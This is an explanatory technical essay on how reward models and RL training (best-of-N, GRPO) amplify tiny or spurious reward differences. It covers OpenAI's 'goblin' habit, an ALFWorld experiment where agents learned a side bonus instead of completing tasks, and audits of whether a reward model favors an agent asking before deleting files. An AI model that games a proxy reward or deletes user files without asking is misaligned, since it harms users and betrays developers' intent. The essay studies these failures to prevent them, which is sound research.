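Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison, the person chooses a large red box over a small blue one, so the data don't show whether size or color mattered.

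Suppose the reward adds a points for being large and b points for being red. The margin in every training comparison is then a + b. When the robot later compares a large blue box with a small red one, the margin for the large box is a − b. The training data never constrained this difference, and the two boxes nearly tie if a and b are close.

| Points for large (a) | Points for red (b) | Margin in training | Margin for large blue over small red |
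|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All four reward models fit the comparisons equally well, and which one a training run finds can depend on its seed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the general point that limited preference data can't separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and two cubes. In the "Pick" task, the larger cube was always red during training. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons per task ordered 95% of new pairs correctly when the colors stayed the same, but 60% when they swapped the colors. Guessing would give 50%. When the model worked from camera images instead, it ordered 17% of the swapped pairs correctly, which suggests that it had mostly learned to prefer red. These figures count correct orderings and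 don't measure the size of the margins.

Increasing the number of comparisons without reasons from 200 to 2,000 per task helped only a little, raising accuracy on the swapped "Pick" pairs from 57.3% to 69.3%. Adding a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", worked much better. Hwang and colleagues' method splits the model's internal representation into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, then trains the model to explain the choice with the matching part. With this method, accuracy rose from 73.3% at 200 comparisons to 91.3% at 2,000. With 1,000 comparisons, of which only a quarter had reasons, it reached 78.3%.

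A developer can also change which comparisons people see. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that a robot should detect which features its training has left undetermined and ask about those next. In the box example, the useful question is whether the person prefers a large blue box or a small red one. If the answers support a margin of 2 for the large box, then a + b = 2 and a − b = 2, so size is worth 2 points and color is worth nothing.

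The disk-cleaning agent could have the same problem. If every response that asked before deleting was also the more polite one, the comparisons can't show whether judges valued asking or politeness. Even a thousand more pairs like these wouldn't resolve the question. It would begin to be resolved by a few pairs in which one response asks curtly and the other deletes politely without asking.

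## How training magnifies small reward differences

If judges usually preferred polite responses, a reward model may score any response with a polite phrase slightly higher, even when the phrase doesn't improve the response. Suppose 10% of an agent's responses begin with "Happy to help!" and the reward model scores them 0.02 higher than equally good responses without it. The bonus is tiny, but it favors the same phrase on every prompt. Whether the phrase becomes a habit depends largely on how the training method uses the size of a score difference.

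### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. If a reward model gives a bonus to responses that contain a certain phrase, and the responses would otherwise have equal scores, a response with the phrase wins whenever the sample contains one. When each response has a 10% chance of containing the phrase, best-of-16 returns one that does 81.5% of the time (1 − 0.9^16), even if the bonus is only a millionth.

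| Responses drawn (N) | Chance that the winner has the phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34.4% |
| 16 | 81.5% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

Best-of-N ignores the size of reward differences, which is an advantage when the reward model ranks responses correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however close its scores are.

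Responses usually differ in other ways that affect their scores. If those differences make the scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.02 for the phrase raises the share of best-of-16 winners that contain it only from 10% to about 10.3%. The bonus has the most effect when the responses would otherwise score nearly the same.

The effect can compound if the winners become training data. In the equal-score example, an agent that learned to imitate the best-of-16 winners would use the phrase in about 81.5% of its responses. A second round of best-of-16 would then select a response containing the phrase practically every time.

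### How GRPO rescales rewards

The number that GRPO computes for each response in a group is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The further an advantage is from zero, the more strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

| Rewards of four responses | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
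| 1, 1, 0.02, 0 | 1.00, 1.00, −0.98, −1.02 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.50 | 0, 0, 1.41, −1.41 |

The first two groups produce the same advantages, although the gap between better and worse responses is 1 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. Shrinking every gap shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. In practice the advantages differ slightly because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in the second group are 0.98 instead of 1.

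In the last two rows, the reward model scores the third response 0.02 too high. This error hardly changes the advantages in the widely spread group, but in the near-tied group it makes the third response the only one that training encourages. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that a given small error changes the advantages more when the group's rewards are closer together.

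Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Scores of 1.02 for asking and 1.00 for deleting then have the same effect as scores of 100 and 0.

The division also makes the KL penalty less effective against near-ties, because GRPO applies the penalty as a separate term that isn't divided. In an evenly split group, the division turns a reward gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, while β stays the same. So a gap of 0.02 at β = 1 barely matters in the exact solution but can change the agent's behavior much more under GRPO.

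By contrast, when all the rewards in a group are identical, their standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The variant DAPO discards such groups, while Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation for every group. These ties are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. For a collection of 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect.

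A small secondary reward can break those ties, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies the difference. *ViRA* (2026) gives the example of a group of twelve correct answers, one of which receives a small penalty ε, such as for zooming in on an image once more. That answer's reward is 11ε/12 below the group average, and the standard deviation is √11 × ε/12. Its advantage is therefore −√11, or about −3.32, however small ε is. A wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers has an advantage of only −1, so training discourages the slightly penalized correct answer more strongly than the wrong one. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) similarly reports that slight changes in a length penalty can noticeably redirect GRPO training.

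Wang (2026) tested the effect directly in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned 10 points for success and none for failure. Wang added a reward for getting better at predicting the next observation, worth at most 0.1 in total per attempt. When every attempt in a group failed, this bonus could account for most of the differences in reward. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but almost never completed a task.

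Reducing the bonus's weight did not help. At weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, and the final success rate was 1% or lower. Keeping the bonus but removing the division brought success back to the level of the baseline agents, which trained without the bonus. Wang added this bonus on purpose and computed it by a fixed rule, so it wasn't an error in a learned reward. But GRPO would rescale an accidental bonus of the same size in the same way.

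### When small differences are noise

Small differences between learned rewards are often mostly noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each reward as the response's true quality plus random noise. The variance of a group's rewards is then roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, so every group ends up with a variance of 1, however much of the original variance was noise.

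For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where response quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the reward variance. On a near-tied prompt where quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, noise makes up about 99%. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which gives both groups the same spread. Without the division, rewards on the near-tied prompt would vary only a tenth as much as on the other, and their noise would have correspondingly less influence.

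Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *RAGEN-2*, a study of agents that act over several turns. They prove a lower limit on the average squared error of GRPO's update for a single prompt:

error ≥ (1/K) × (noise variance / total reward variance) × G

K is the number of responses, and G measures how strongly the responses' probabilities react to changes in the network. The fraction in the middle is the share of the total variance that comes from noise. In the example above, this share is about 0.01 for the first prompt and 0.99 for the near-tied one. If the other terms are equal, the limit is a hundred times higher for the near-tied prompt. Drawing more responses lowers the limit in proportion.

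Random errors partly cancel over many prompts because they push training in different directions. The bonus for "Happy to help!" doesn't cancel because it pushes the same way every time. Sampling more responses per prompt would only give a more precise estimate of its effect.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using 10,000 user prompts and scores from a reward model. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model compares responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its win rate on creative-writing prompts from another test, ArenaHard, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The average number of distinct answers it gave to open-ended questions rose from 2.08 to 2.28, still far below the average of 5.28 before training. The team trained only one model per method, so chance may explain part of these differences. On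 math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, which fits their analysis because those rewards contain no noise.

### When small differences are real

The division had better results in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, in which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer requests for recommendations on Reddit. One version of the reward scored each title by the share of human repliers who had named it. If 40 people replied and only one of the model's lists in a group contains a title any of them named, GRPO's division gives that list the same advantage whether one person or all 40 named the title. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that the division can amplify one person's vote by a factor as large as the number of repliers.

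One training run with this reward became unstable, and the policy's KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Training was stable once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. Dividing by each group's standard deviation then worked better than dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. For a two-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of the repliers' titles that appeared among the model's 20 recommendations by 0.58 percentage points. With a simpler reward of 1 for any title that someone had named, it raised the share by 0.69 points, but it made no clear difference for larger models. The researchers conclude that the amplified single vote is a worst case and not a typical outcome.

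This result is compatible with the noise analysis. A title that one person recommended may still be a good answer, so the policy can learn something from a single vote, but it learns nothing useful from a bonus for a stock phrase. Li, Zhang and colleagues themselves expect the division to help when rewards are reliable.

*GDPO* (2026) shows that removing the division can keep a model from learning what a weaker reward is meant to teach. The models were trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct output format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the correct format with the division and 0% without it, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the division also speeds up learning by adjusting the step size for each prompt. In its math experiments,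 the benefit was strongest and most consistent in the middle of training.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which amplifies a formatting reward the developer wants and an accidental bonus for a phrase in the same way. Removing the division from every group can weaken both. Rounding the scores to coarse levels is more selective, since it can turn the smallest gaps into exact ties, which GRPO ignores.

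### Near-ties without the division

Without the division, a near-tie may hardly change the policy at all. For a choice between two behaviors, this follows from extending Bay and Yearick's formulas from right-or-wrong rewards to any two scores. Let p be the current probability of the behavior with the higher score. With large groups and no KL penalty, each update raises the logarithm of its odds in proportion to

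- without the division: margin × p(1 − p)
- with the division: √(p(1 − p))

The second expression does not include the margin. If the agent asks 10% of the time and the margin is 0.02, the first expression equals 0.0018 and the second equals 0.3. At the same learning rate, the division makes the first training step about 167 times larger.

Razin and colleagues studied how slowly a policy can learn without the division. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses the policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of this variance. If every gap between scores shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the variance falls by a factor of a million, and the minimum time rises by a factor of 100.

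Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slow. To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and made a modified version that ranked all responses the same way but gave them scores that were closer together. They put the scores from this version and five ordinary reward models on a common scale, then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each and compared the results. They used the RLOO algorithm, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

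On the policy's own responses, the ordinary reward models ordered 59% to 66% of pairs correctly, while the modified version ordered all of them correctly. Yet the true reward rose significantly more slowly with the modified version. Razin and colleagues also trained directly on the true reward, for seven cases in all. Across these cases, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward after one pass through the data. The result agrees with the theorem, though seven cases are few.

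The variance in the theorem is an average over all training prompts. If variance is low on every prompt, a developer can compensate by scaling up the rewards or the learning rate, but these changes apply to every prompt and can't be used to correct for one near-tied prompt among many with wide margins. On such a prompt, the policy may largely keep the reference model's behavior, unless something it learns from other prompts generalizes to this one.

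Wang, Gui and colleagues compared the rewards' contribution to each policy update with that of the KL penalty and a bonus for randomness. As reward variance fell, the rewards contributed less while the other two terms contributed about as much as before, so those two terms dominated the updates on near-tied prompts.

They then trained one agent on a box-pushing puzzle using only the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance, and another using only the quarter with the lowest. The first solved 21.1% of puzzles and the second 11.0%. Difficulty may explain part of this gap, because a prompt that an agent always solves or always fails also has low reward variance.

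### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an irrelevant difference in reward led to a habit in widely used models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be playful. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

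OpenAI then compared pairs of training responses to the same task, one with creature words and one without. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A preference can therefore produce a habit even if it is absent from nearly a quarter of the datasets.

OpenAI reports "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors but doesn't give the size of the differences, so the scores may not have been close. The case is evidence that training can amplify an irrelevant difference, but it isn't a measured example of a near-tie. OpenAI also doesn't name the training algorithm, so we don't know whether a step like GRPO's division contributed.

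OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without those instructions.

OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop that resembles repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own best-of-N samples. The reward favored playful responses, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. Some of its responses then became fine-tuning examples, which made the model still more likely to mention them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. These findings support the explanation, but OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of the reused responses from the direct effect of the reward.

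In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy setting, but goblins and gremlins appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress such mentions.

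## Measuring how well a reward model separates behaviors

OpenAI found the reward behind the goblin habit by comparing matched responses, but only after the habit had reached users. To find such a reward before training, a developer has to test the reward model itself. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher, whether by 0.01 or by 10.

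Suppose two reward models with the same scale both have 95% accuracy on 100 pairs. On the pairs they order correctly, the first model's margin is about 2 and the second's is about 0.01. If retraining shifts each margin at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first model keeps practically all of its correct orderings, while the second loses about 46 of its 95.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that a narrow error on an ambiguous pair is far better than a confident error. It uses RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs, to compare a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with one trained on graded preferences. The average error size fell from 3.827 with the standard model to 0.501 with the graded one, a much larger improvement than in accuracy. Some of that drop could come from a smaller score scale, since halving every score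 also halves every error.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. Both use a tolerance ε, and any gap of ε or less counts as a tie.

- Discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε), when a is better than b
- Specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε), when a and b are equally good

Oversensitivity is the chance that the reward model scores two equally good responses more than the tolerance ε apart. It equals one minus specificity. Raising ε increases specificity but lowers discriminative ability. A developer needs both numbers, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would have perfect specificity and no discriminative ability.

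These definitions assume that true ties exist. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people can perceive only a limited number of quality levels, so many responses share a level. If we require equal scores for equally good responses, accuracy at ε = 0 is an average of the two measures, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs in the test. Most benchmarks contain only unequal pairs, so specificity has no weight, and a reward model with any specificity could score 94% on RewardBench.

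### Perfect ordering with unequal scores for equal answers

A simple noise model shows how a reward model can order every unequal pair correctly and still be oversensitive:

score = s × quality + constant + noise

A reward model with 100% accuracy can still give equally good answers very different scores and give a correct answer almost the same score as a wrong one. Suppose the reward is a constant plus s times quality plus noise, where quality is a whole number and the noise always lies between −s/2 and s/2. Let s = 1 and the constant be zero, with a quality of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones. Wrong answers then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and correct answers between 0.5 and 1.5, so every correct answer beats every wrong one. But two correct answers can score 0.6 and 1.4, while a correct answer at 0.51 leads a wrong one at 0.49 by only 0.02.

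If the noise is uniform over its range, both measures can be computed from areas in a square whose sides represent the noise in each response, with s = 1. For equally good responses, the gap exceeds ε in two corner triangles with a combined area of (1 − ε)², so specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)². For responses one level apart, the better one leads by ε or less in a single corner triangle with an area of ε²/2, so discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2.

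| Tolerance ε, as a fraction of s | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 99% | 79% |

The average never exceeds five sixths, so no tolerance can fully correct these scores. (Grouping the scores into well-chosen levels can, in theory, bring both measures to 100%.) Viswanathan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for bell-shaped noise, though they doubt that real noise is the same size at every quality level.

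"Noise" here can be a fixed bias toward a famous name or a hedged tone, which a policy can learn to exploit. The score need not change when the reward model scores the same response again.

### Scoring the Wimbledon answers

The eight Wimbledon answers show how the measures work on real scores. Six answers are correct and two are wrong, which gives 12 unequal pairs and 16 equal pairs, 15 between correct answers and one between the wrong ones.

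Skywork V1 orders 11 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly, an accuracy of 92% on this prompt. Its one error is to score Jack Sock, a wrong answer, half a point above the doubles champion Robert Farah. At a tolerance of 3, Farah's lead of 2.6 over the other wrong answer, Martina Hingis, also stops counting, so discriminative ability is 10 of 12, or 83.3%. Specificity is only 25% because the model separates most of the equally good answers by more than 3 points, which accuracy does not measure.

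ArmoRM does worse on both measures. At a tolerance of 0.008, it separates 7 of the 12 unequal pairs in the right direction and treats 3 of the 16 equal pairs as ties. One of those three is the pair of wrong answers.

### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, included 102 prompts with several equally correct answers. One asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and endless wrong ones. This "Ties" subset has two tests:

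- accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one
- margin, which requires the lowest correct answer to lead the highest wrong answer by more than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers

Suppose the correct answers range from 4 for violet to 5 for red. If the highest wrong answer, brown, scores 2, violet leads it by 2, which is more than the spread of 1 among the correct answers, so the reward model passes both tests. If brown scores 3.5, the model passes the accuracy test but fails the margin test. Multiplying every score by ten would change neither result, so the margin test works across reward models with different scales. Malik and colleagues wanted the reward for being correct to outweigh the reward for choosing one correct answer over another.

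The final score weights accuracy at 60% and margin at 40%. In 2025, the reward model with the best overall result on the benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model, scored 81.2 on Ties. A smaller model from the same family scored 67.4.

Training on more varied comparisons can evidently improve a reward model's Ties score substantially, though the benefit depends on the starting model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. Their best models scored 62.4 and 56.0 on Ties with one dataset each, and 87.6 with both. Reward models trained from a Tulu model scored 56.1 and 57.5 with one dataset each, and only 60.6 with both.

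Language models used as judges can instead be too insensitive to differences between responses. When Malik and colleagues asked them to rate responses from 1 to 10, they often gave several candidates the same rating, even though only one was correct. On the parts of the benchmark with four candidates, the researchers gave half credit when the correct response shared the top rating with one other. If used in training, these tied ratings would give correct and incorrect responses exactly the same reward.

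Viswanathan and colleagues object that the margin test still permits a lot of oversensitivity. In the first rainbow example, the reward model passes the test even though it scores red a full point above violet. If every response in a GRPO group is correct, the lead over brown does not affect the calculation. GRPO rescales the gap between red and violet, and the policy learns to prefer red.

They therefore applied their own measures to the same 102 prompts, treating all correct answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They normalized the scores for each prompt, then used a tolerance of 0.10, roughly a tenth of the spread among the responses.

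| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Ties accuracy | Ties margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

Skywork V1 almost always separates a correct answer from a wrong one, but it also separates 57.6% of the equally good pairs. The noise model predicts similar results. With two quality levels, its scores can span 2s. Setting ε to a tenth of that span (ε = 0.2) gives a discriminative ability of 98% and a specificity of 36%.

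The specificity figures are probably somewhat too low, because a reward model loses specificity when it scores a near miss above an absurd answer, which is a sensible distinction even though both are wrong. The normalization also makes the result depend on which answers are in the test. Adding one gibberish answer with a very low score would widen the spread of scores and turn other gaps into ties.

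### Rewording the input

Rewording two responses can help estimate the error in their margin without knowing the ideal margin. If both responses keep their meaning, the better one should stay better.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should preserve either the meaning or the ranking. When a language model paraphrased the prompt and both responses, the accuracy of ten publicly available reward models fell by 7.9 to 15.6 percentage points. The share of reversed preferences may be larger than the drop in accuracy, because any pairs that changed from wrong to right would offset new errors. But some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, since the researchers checked them only on a small scale.

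In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one Skywork model fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, so some of its apparent ability to recognize correct mathematics was a preference for boxed answers. They also found alterations that changed the scores a great deal but left most rankings intact, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable margins.

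*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for rewordings that reverse a reward model's preferences. It finds the five words or word pieces in each response that most affect the reward difference, then has GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning. It repeats this until the preference reverses, up to 15 times. On a test set about harmlessness, this reversed 41.0% of the preferences that an eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model had got right. The figures were 37.8% for a smaller Skywork model and 53.2% for Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety. On questions about factual truth, it reversed at least 60% of the correct preferences of each model.

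These are worst-case rates, because the method keeps searching until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Ordinary rewording would reverse fewer preferences. Some edits also change the tone, so a judge might reasonably like the new version less. In a published example about drinking, "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding".

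The same work trained a classifier to recognize reversed pairs from the reward model's internal activity. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents this activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It was 94.6% accurate on GPT-4o's paraphrases of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 50.9% for a classifier that used the raw activity. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%. The classifier had apparently learned GPT-4o's style as well as signs of unstable preferences, so it isn't yet dependable.

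Neither study reports how reversals depend on the original margin. We expect reversals to be concentrated among near-ties, because rewording reverses a preference only if it shifts the score difference by more than the margin. If rewording shifts the difference at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, it reverses a margin of 0.02 about 48% of the time, a margin of 0.5 about 16% of the time, and a margin of 2 about once in 30,000 rewordings. But a systematic preference, such as the one for boxed answers, can reverse a wide margin too.

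*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) provides indirect evidence from robotics. It measures how unstable ten models' rewards are under paraphrase and how often each model scores the more successful of two robot attempts higher. The most stable model ordered 82.4% of pairs correctly, and the least stable 61.4%. Across all ten, instability and accuracy correlated at about −0.9. Because this result compares models, it can't show which pairs are fragile within a model.

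### Auditing the margin on one choice

A benchmark average covers thousands of unrelated prompts, so it can't show whether a reward model clearly favors asking before deletion. A developer can check this by measuring only the margin between the rewards for asking first and for deleting without asking.

Each test pair should contain one response that asks before deleting files and one that deletes them without asking. The two responses should match in length, tone and politeness. The requests should vary in what the files are, how the user writes and whether a backup exists. Informed judges should confirm that asking is better in every pair. A separate set, such as pairs about image previews, should contain true ties.

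Where possible, the responses should come from the policy the developer plans to train. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train a Tulu policy. The three with the highest benchmark scores were built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct, and led to worse policies than most of the lower-scoring reward models built on Tulu. A good score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model will perform with a particular policy.

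To **normalize the scores**, the developer subtracts the score for deleting from the score for asking to get each prompt's margin, then divides every margin by one fixed number for that reward model, such as the typical gap between two ordinary responses to the same everyday prompt. Normalizing each prompt separately would stretch a near-tie until it looked like a wide margin, much as GRPO does. The raw margins are also worth keeping, since β acts on those.

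To estimate the tolerance, the developer rewords each pair and measures how much its margin changes. *RMGAP* (2026) similarly paraphrases each prompt twice, changing the wording and sentence structure but keeping the preference. The developer could also retrain the reward model, or compare several, to include the variation between runs in the estimate.

An average margin can look healthy even when the reward model strongly rewards deletion on a small group of requests, so it helps to report the whole distribution of margins. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) includes both this distribution and pairwise accuracy among its evaluation measures. For a safety-critical choice, the lower tail and the share of margins with the wrong sign matter most.

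In this example, the audit covers two reward models and 200 matched pairs about irreplaceable files. All the numbers are invented. A normalized margin of 1 equals the typical gap in reward between two ordinary responses, and the tolerance, estimated from rewording, is 0.3.

| Normalized margin for asking | Pairs, model A | Pairs, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.3 | 8 | 1 |
| −0.3 to 0 | 2 | 9 |
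| 0 to 0.3 | 4 | 70 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 26 | 90 |
| Above 1 | 160 | 30 |
| **Share with the wrong sign** | 5% | 5% |
| **10th percentile** | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Lowest margin** | −2.1 | −0.35 |

Both models have an accuracy of 95%, but they need different repairs. Model B has near-ties on 79 of the 200 pairs, and rewording or retraining could reverse many of them, so it needs a wider margin across the whole range of requests. Model A has only six near-ties, but it scores deletion clearly higher in eight pairs. If the developer finds that the user was in a hurry in all eight, Model A needs comparisons in which a hurried user still wants the agent to ask, because a wider average margin would not fix those errors.

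Suppose the developer also tests 40 true ties about image previews. Model A scores 14 of them as equal within the tolerance, and model B scores 34 as equal. Their specificities are 35% and 85%, while their discriminative abilities on the irreplaceable files are 93% and 60%. Model B has the higher average of the two measures, 72.5% to model A's 64%, even though it barely distinguishes asking from deleting in two fifths of the cases where the difference matters. An arbitrary habit about image previews does little harm, so a developer auditing a dangerous choice should report the two measures separately.

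Sample size limits what an audit can establish. Even if all 200 margins had the right sign, the true share of wrong signs could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the pairs are an independent sample of the requests the agent will receive. If the pairs were 200 variations on one folder of photographs, the conclusion would be much weaker.

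## How much the random seed decides

An audit describes a single reward model. If the developer trains it again on the same comparisons with a different seed, every margin shifts a little, which may reverse a near-tie. Pretraining and policy training also add randomness.

### Three stages, three seeds

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. The pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data, and sometimes which data the model is trained on. The reward model and the policy usually both start from a pretrained model, so this seed can affect either one.

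The reward-model seed fixes the initial weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the comparisons. The policy seed fixes the order of the prompts and, in methods such as GRPO, the responses sampled and scored during training. Many developers save money with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The seed then also sets the initial values of those weights.

Even two runs with the same seed can differ. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a question-answering system that uses reinforcement learning. Rerunning its training with the same seed moved the average result on five datasets by 0.0010, because of details such as the order in which the hardware added numbers. Changing the seed that orders the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.0054.

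### Crossing the seeds

To find out how much each seed matters, a developer can train every combination. Five pretrained models with five reward-model seeds each give 25 reward models, and five policy seeds for each of those give 125 policies. For one pair of responses, the margin in any of the 25 reward models is

margin = overall average + pretraining effect + reward-model effect + effect of the combination

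How well a run does may depend mostly on the combination of initial weights and data order. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, took ten pretraining runs and paired the initial weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original performance did not predict how well its weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other weights. For simplicity, the reward-model effect and the combination can therefore count as one source of variation, the variation among reward models that share a pretrained model.

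Suppose the margin on the disk request averages 0.02 across the 25 reward models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pretraining effect has a standard deviation of 0.16, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.12. Their variances add up to the total, 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04, so pretraining accounts for 64% of the variance.

A developer with only one pretrained model can't measure that 64%. If that model's effect happens to be +0.16, the margin averages 0.18 over repeated reward-model training and 93% of the reward models rank asking first, so the order looks nearly settled. With a pretrained model whose effect is −0.16, only 12% would rank asking first.

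A policy's results also vary by chance, since an agent that asks 60% of the time may ask in seven of ten trials or in five. For agents that move through small grid worlds, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) divides the variance in results among the training seed, the map, the combination of seed and map, and chance in a single attempt. If prompts replaced maps, the variance from the combination of seed and prompt would show how much the pattern of choices across prompts differs between seeds.

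Testing more prompts doesn't make up for having few seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) used 120 prompts to compare two ways of choosing training data, but treated its three pairs of training runs as the sample. The differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, which are too few and too uneven to support a conclusion.

We know of no study that crosses all three seeds. The best evidence on reward models crosses two.

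### Twenty-five reward models with similar accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 were almost the same in accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on replies from an assistant, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

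Their choices were much less alike. Eisenstein and colleagues gave pairs of reward models the same N responses and counted how often both scored the same response highest. These are the results for summaries at the largest size:

| Responses drawn (N) | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
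| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

Across both tasks and all three model sizes, reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the best of 16 responses only 39% to 45% of the time, so using a larger model didn't remove the disagreement. Those that shared a pretrained model agreed 55% to 70% of the time.

Agreement falls as N grows partly because the highest scores in a larger sample are closer together. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two responses leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best of 16 leads the runner-up by 0.48. Drawing more responses therefore makes near-ties more common among the top scores, which best-of-N selects from.

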